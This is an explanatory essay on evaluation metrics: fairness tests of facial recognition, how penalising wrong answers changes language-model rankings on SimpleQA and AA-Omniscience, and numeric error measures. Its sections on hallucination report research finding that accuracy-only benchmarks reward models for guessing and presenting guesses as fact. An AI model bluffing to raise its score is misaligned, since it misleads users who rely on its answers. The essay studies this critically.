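Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, where photo quality was consistent, to check whether worse photos from some African parliaments had caused the gap. Microsoft's classifier made errors there only on darker women, for whom its accuracy was 76.2%. That supports their conclusion that photo quality doesn't fully explain the gap. But only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter women, and a classifier with a 10% error rate would get all 27 right about 6% of the time.

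Having several photos of each person doesn't solve the problem because, as with the marketplace's customers, related observations carry less information than their number suggests. The National Physical Laboratory had about ten photos of each of the 60 Black women in its test. If the photos were independent, the standard error on the 9.9% false positive rate for these women would be about 1.2 percentage points, but the laboratory reports 2.6.

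Small groups also make it easier to pass a test of fairness. One way for a system to count as equitable under the laboratory's definition is to show no statistically significant differences between groups, which is more likely when the test is smaller. Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no significant differences at a threshold of 55, where the share of people found ranged from 86% of white men to 94% of Black men. A confidence interval for each gap would be more useful to a police force, because it would show how large a difference the test could have missed.

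Noise affects worst-group accuracy most, because the group with the lowest score may have scored low partly by chance. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate for each of 50 groups, and the test has 100 people per group. The lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 83%. An evaluator can avoid this bias by finding the worst group on one half of the data and measuring its accuracy on the other half.

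A better remedy is to collect more people from small groups. The standard error of the error rate for darker women would be nearly nine points with the 22 in IJB-A, but 2.5 points with the 271 in the parliamentary set. Even if the test set is balanced, the evaluator can weight each group by its share of the real population when averaging.

### Choosing the groups

Evaluators also have to choose how to define the groups. Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type because people of the same race can vary widely in skin tone, and because racial categories differ between countries and change over time. They acknowledge that the Fitzpatrick scale is skewed towards lighter skin, and that the labels "male" and "female" leave out transgender people. The National Physical Laboratory used volunteers' self-reported ethnicity, and NIST uses region of birth.

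The choice of groups changes what an evaluation finds. At a threshold of 0.8, Cognitec's software has a false positive rate of 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. Splitting the results by ethnicity as well shows that the difference comes from Black women, whose rate is 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for Black men. Among Asian subjects, men have the higher rate, though the difference isn't significant. An evaluator who looked only at sex would have concluded that the software was somewhat worse for women in general.

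Finer groups can reveal more, but each contains fewer people. The false positive rate is 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41, so young Black women may have a rate well above 9.9%. But splitting the 60 Black women into the laboratory's four age groups would leave about 15 in each. Testing many groupings also makes false findings more likely. The difference between women and men has a p-value of 0.025, which would not be significant after a strict correction for the laboratory's six comparisons of false positive rates. The differences by ethnicity and between Black women and men would still be significant.

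The laboratory chose the three largest ethnic groups in the population and in arrest records. This rule is defensible because it follows from how police use the software, but it left 24 volunteers of mixed or other ethnicity without a result of their own. Fixing such a rule before seeing any results, as Armstrong and Collopy advised for error measures, at least prevents an evaluator from choosing the groups that make a product look fair.

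## Language models answering questions

The classifiers in *Gender Shades* labelled each face as male or female, so every label was right or wrong. A language model can also answer that it doesn't know. Accuracy, usually the main metric reported for language models, counts that response as wrong. A model that always guesses can therefore score higher than an equally knowledgeable model that declines to answer when it is unsure.

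### Two models on SimpleQA

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes a test of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer that doesn't change over time. Two people answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept only those on which they agreed. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that names the right footballer but adds that another player may also have scored counts as incorrect, however much it hedges. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the questions have a fault, such as ambiguous wording. Most of the questions also had to be ones that at least one of two older OpenAI models answered falsely, so error rates on SimpleQA are probably higher than on everyday questions.

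OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's smaller models on this test.

| Share of questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, has higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 51 more, getting two more right and 49 more wrong.

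One remedy is to calculate accuracy only over the questions a model attempted. That gives 24/99 = 24% for o4-mini and 22/48 = 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But a model that answered one question correctly and declined the other 4,325 would score 100%.

Another remedy is to subtract $k$ points for each wrong answer and give nothing for abstaining:

$$\text{Score} = \text{share correct} - k \times \text{share wrong}$$

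If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses $k$ points, o4-mini scores $24 - 75k$ per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores $22 - 26k$. The two models tie at a penalty of about 0.04 points, and gpt-5-thinking-mini leads at any higher penalty. Because the published percentages are rounded, the tie could fall between 0.02 and 0.06. Accuracy, which ranks o4-mini first, is therefore a suitable metric only if a wrong answer does almost no harm compared with no answer.

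### When it pays to answer

Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of being right about a question. If it answers, it gains one point with probability $p$ and loses $k$ points with probability $1-p$, so its expected score is $p - k(1-p)$. Abstaining scores zero. Answering is better when

$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{k}{k+1}$$

The table gives this threshold for several penalties, with the two models' scores per 100 questions.

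| Penalty per wrong answer | Answer if confidence is above | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | 50% | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | 75% | −201 | −56 |
| 9 | 90% | −651 | −212 |

Even at a penalty of 1, both models score lower than a program that answers "I don't know" to everything. Some of the negative scores may be unfair, because nobody told the models about the penalty.

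An evaluator can also score wrong answers as zero and award $t = k/(k+1)$ points for abstaining. With a penalty of 3, the scores for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer are 1, 0 and −3. With a reward of 0.75 for abstaining, they are 1, 0.75 and 0. Subtracting 0.75 from each score in the second scheme and dividing by 0.25 gives the scores in the first, so the two schemes always rank models the same way.

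Some school exams have long deducted points for wrong answers. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses 1/3 of a point, a blind guess scores zero on average. A student who can rule out one option still gains on average by guessing.

### The argument that benchmarks reward guessing

Most language model benchmarks set the penalty to zero, which makes the threshold zero too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this helps explain why models keep producing hallucinations (plausible false statements).

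A right-or-wrong grader gives one point to at least one possible response and nothing to any abstention. A test-taker who is unsure of the answer therefore has a higher expected score from guessing than from abstaining. For example, a model that doesn't know a person's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right if it gives a random date. Over 1,000 such questions, guessing would add about three correct answers and 997 false ones, and accuracy would go up.

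The paper also explains why such errors arise before any grading. Models first learn to predict text, and some facts, such as the birthday in an obituary, have no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could teach the model to abstain on these questions, but abstaining would lower its accuracy score.

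"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards to see how common right-or-wrong grading is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, a set of programming problems on which an incorrect patch and an admission of uncertainty both score zero. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so even there a bluff may score higher than an abstention. Language models used as graders also sometimes accept long wrong answers as correct.

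One of the nine, Humanity's Last Exam, also publishes a calibration error based on each model's stated confidence. Calibration error doesn't detect guessing either. A model that answered every question wrong and stated 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero.

### Objections

The proof applies to a test-taker that maximises its score. Whether it explains real models depends on how much benchmark scores influence training. Kalai and colleagues don't measure this influence, but they argue that developers in effect optimise these scores when they choose data and algorithms. Developers can also reward abstention in their own training, even if public leaderboards don't. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it was two points less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so benchmark accuracy doesn't settle every decision.

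Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, agrees that leading benchmarks discourage abstention, but says new scoring rules are necessary but not sufficient. He notes that training for honesty has already narrowed the gap in released models, even though the benchmarks haven't changed. He also cites contrary evidence from a 2025 study by Kirichenko and colleagues, in which extra training for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, although this figure comes from only two pairs of models. Such training usually rewards a correct final answer but not declining to answer.

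Another objection is that no single penalty is right for every question. Wrongly expanding an acronym does little harm, but giving the wrong weight limit for a lift could kill someone. Kalai and colleagues therefore want each question to state its own penalty, as exam papers do. When the penalty is hidden, cautious models do better at high penalties and bold ones at low penalties, but a model that is told the penalty can adjust, so one model could be the best at every penalty. They also want to add these instructions to established benchmarks, because developers pay less attention to separate hallucination tests. The preprint pairs a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.

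This proposal's weakness is that people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering. A model could abstain correctly when a question states the penalty and still present guesses as fact in ordinary use. The published version of the paper acknowledges this limitation, and also that correct, wrong and abstained are crude categories. Many useful replies are partly right or openly tentative.

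### Penalties in practice

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four leading models on SimpleQA in February 2026. The table gives each model's accuracy and its score with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, both per 100 questions. Accuracy minus score is the number of wrong answers, and the model abstained on the remaining questions. For the last column, the prompt told the model how abstentions and wrong answers would count.

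| Model | Accuracy | Wrong | Abstained | Score | Score with the rule stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 7 | 14 |

Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on a third of the questions, which put it clearly last on accuracy but second on the penalised score. When the prompt stated the rule, all four models scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.5 was last again. It had less to gain from the instruction because it was already abstaining often. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which means they answered many questions they were too unlikely to get right.

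To reduce false answers, the researchers also had each model answer twice, compare its two answers and abstain if they disagreed. When the prompt didn't include the scoring rule, this lowered the accuracy of all four models, by between 3 and 13 points, and raised all four penalised scores. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. The researchers report that it helps at every penalty, including zero, when the prompt includes the rule. At zero, however, they used a different procedure in which the model picked the better of its two answers, so that result doesn't show that models can abstain without losing accuracy.

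A rerun compared GPT-5-mini and o4-mini with and without an instruction to guess if unsure. Without it, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of questions right and abstained on 63.2%, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and abstained on 2.6%. With it, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so most of o4-mini's original lead in accuracy came from guessing more often. The instruction made GPT-5-mini answer about 62 more questions in every 100, of which it got about six right. Abstaining on those questions therefore scores better than guessing if each wrong answer loses more than roughly 0.1 of the credit for a right one.

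Penalties can also change the ranking of products that look up documents before answering. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) gave three such systems the same 1,000 documents and a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and scored them with a penalty of 4 per wrong answer.

| System | Accuracy | Abstained | Penalised score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.793 |
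| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.862 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.767 |

Part of the change comes from an extra rule. The documents didn't contain the answers to 18 of the questions, and a system lost 4 points for each of these it answered, even if it was right. The researchers wanted to catch systems that fall back on what the model learned in training, because a company would not want that from a tool meant to answer from the company's files. Gemini's system answered 98% of these questions, and the other two answered about a fifth.

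Do Rosario and colleagues report that OpenAI's system leads at every penalty from 1 to 9. On the same figures without the extra rule, Gemini's system is slightly ahead at a penalty of 1 (0.938 against 0.929), and OpenAI's leads once the penalty passes about 2. At a penalty of 4, the difference between these two systems just misses statistical significance after a correction for multiple comparisons. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, but the company's product came last of the three systems on the penalised score.

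### A benchmark that penalises errors

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of difficult factual questions in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39% each, and *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that only three models scored above zero. Of the questions they didn't get right, Grok 4 answered 64% wrongly and GPT-5 81%. Grok 4 was therefore wrong on about 39% of all questions and GPT-5 on about 49%, giving scores of roughly 0 and −10.

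The model with the highest accuracy has often not been the one with the highest score.

| Ranking | First by accuracy | First by penalised score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 (39%) | a Claude model |
| Earlier in 2026 | GPT-5.5 (57%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (33) |
| Later in 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (67%) | GPT-6 Astra (44) |
| Current version | Claude Fable 5.2 (79%) | Claude Fable 5.2 (67) |

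At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead on the penalised score to its models' low rate of false answers. In the second ranking, GPT-5.5 came third on the penalised score with 20 points, and it must have been wrong on about 37% of the questions. In the third ranking, Claude Fable 5.1 was one point behind GPT-6 Astra, which is too small a gap to tell which model is better.

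The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026 and leaves out questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both accuracy (79%) and score (67), which together imply that it was wrong on about 12% of the questions. With a penalty of 9 per wrong answer, the same answers would score 79 − 108 = −29, so even the leading model answers too readily for uses that need 90% confidence.

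The website also ranks models by hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. Two versions of Gemini 4 lead with 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third with 8%. Claude Fable 5.2's rate is 12/21, or more than half. Like accuracy among attempted questions, this measure is flawed because a model can score well by rarely answering. A model that got 5% right, 5% wrong and abstained on the rest would have a rate of 5/95, about 5%, but would be of little use to anyone who wanted an answer.

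### How wrong is a wrong number?

Accuracy also ignores the size of an error when the answer is a number. *Time to Revisit Exact Match* (Abbood, Meng and Collier, 2025) gives an example with two questions. One asks how many hours before an anaesthetic a patient should stop taking a drug, and the correct answer is 8. The other asks for the time difference between two people, which is 3 hours. Model A answers 8 and 5, and model B answers 24 and 3. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but A is off by 2 hours in total and B by 16.

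The researchers collected 3,434 questions whose answers are dates or durations. About half came from Test of Time, a set of artificial problems, and half from TempTabQA, which asks about Wikipedia tables. Six open models from 2024 and 2025 answered the questions, with and without worked examples in the prompt. The researchers scored the same answers by exact match, which gives no credit for near misses, and by the forecasting measures sMAPE and MASE.

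Their sMAPE divides each error by the sum of the prediction and the actual value, so it can't exceed 100%. Their MASE, as they describe it, divides by the average distance of the correct answers from their mean within each group of similar questions, because the questions are not a time series and so have no naive forecast to divide by. This makes an error of ten years large for questions about athletes' ages and small for questions about the founding dates of cities.

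The model rankings by exact match and sMAPE agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.82 on Test of Time and 0.92 on TempTabQA. The published figures are negative because a high exact match is good and a high sMAPE is bad. The correlation between the exact-match and MASE rankings was only about 0.4 on both benchmarks. The best model was Llama-3.3-70B by exact match and Qwen2.5-14B by sMAPE. Llama-3.1-8B came last by exact match but second by MASE.

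The close agreement with sMAPE is mostly arithmetic. A correct answer adds nothing to the error, so on any set of questions

$$\text{sMAPE} = \text{share wrong} \times \text{average percentage error of the wrong answers}$$

If a model gets 20% of the questions wrong and its wrong answers have an average error of 25%, its sMAPE is 5%. The sMAPE ranking can differ from the exact-match ranking only if the average error of wrong answers differs between models, and that average can never exceed 100%. The researchers also score an unreadable answer as a 100% error in sMAPE and as wrong in exact match, which brings the two measures closer together.

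MASE has no upper limit, so a few absurd answers can determine a model's score. On the less popular Wikipedia tables, Qwen2.5-14B's exact match fell from 80% to 74% when the prompt had no worked examples, while its MASE rose from 0.17 to 16.09. One model answered 127 hours for a baking task that takes about two.

The measures also cover different questions. The researchers left dates and calendar years out of sMAPE because a percentage error in a calendar year means as little as one in a Celsius temperature. MASE includes them but drops unreadable answers. Without worked examples, Llama-3.1-8B's MASE on TempTabQA covers 1,225 of the 1,737 questions, compared with 1,708 for Qwen2.5-7B. Abbood and colleagues suspect that the Llama models do well on MASE because their developers did not train them on synthetic data. The dropped answers could also explain part of this result, since Llama-3.1-8B's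 512 unreadable answers did not count against it on MASE.

The MASE figures are also doubtful. On one part of Test of Time, a baseline that gives the median answer to every question has a MASE of 0.04, better than any of the models, even though Llama-3.3-70B got about 90% of those questions exactly right. A constant guess can't score below 0.5 when errors are divided by the average distance of the same answers from their mean, so MASE must have been calculated another way. The formula printed in the paper divides each error by that one answer's own distance from the mean, which could produce such a low figure. MASE's weak correlation with exact match is therefore poor evidence about how a properly scaled error would rank these models.

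The study found that 49% of the wrong answers on TempTabQA were off by exactly one. Many of these questions ask for a duration or an age, and if a table gives only someone's year of birth, two ages a year apart can both be correct. Exact match gives an answer that is off by one the same score as Llama-3.3-70B's answer of 0.057 days for the Ingenuity helicopter's flight to Mars, for which the benchmark's answer is 418 days.

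### Long answers and sudden gains

Exact match is strictest for answers with many steps, because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each right with probability $q$, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability $q^{10}$.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
| --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
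| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

As the chance of getting each step right rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the score on the whole task stays near zero for most of that range. It then goes from 11% to 60% as the chance rises from 0.80 to 0.95. A small test exaggerates the effect, because at 0.60 per step a model would fail all of 100 tasks more than half the time and so would seem to have no ability.

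The choice of metric can affect whether language models seem to improve gradually or suddenly as they get larger. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, listed tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent, but acknowledged that exact match on long answers could hide gradual progress. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) went further in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that the choice of metric produced most of the sudden gains. When they rescored arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 family by the number of wrong tokens, the jump became a steady improvement. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under exact match or a similar all-or-nothing score for multiple-choice questions.

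Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and it isn't clear how much credit 37 should get. Du, Zeng and colleagues challenged the claim about metrics in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They found that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a certain point, then improved, even when the score was continuous.

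The metric seems to explain many of the sudden gains, but not all. Scoring single steps is better for forecasting because it shows progress while the whole-task score is still near zero. But for someone who needs all ten steps done, the rise in the whole-task score from 11% to 60% is a real change in what the model can be used for.

The formula is only a rough guide, because errors on different steps are rarely independent. A model with an 80% chance per step would complete 80% of the tasks instead of 11% if it got every step right on the tasks it understood and every step wrong on the others. A model that checks its work can also correct an early mistake before it reaches the final answer.
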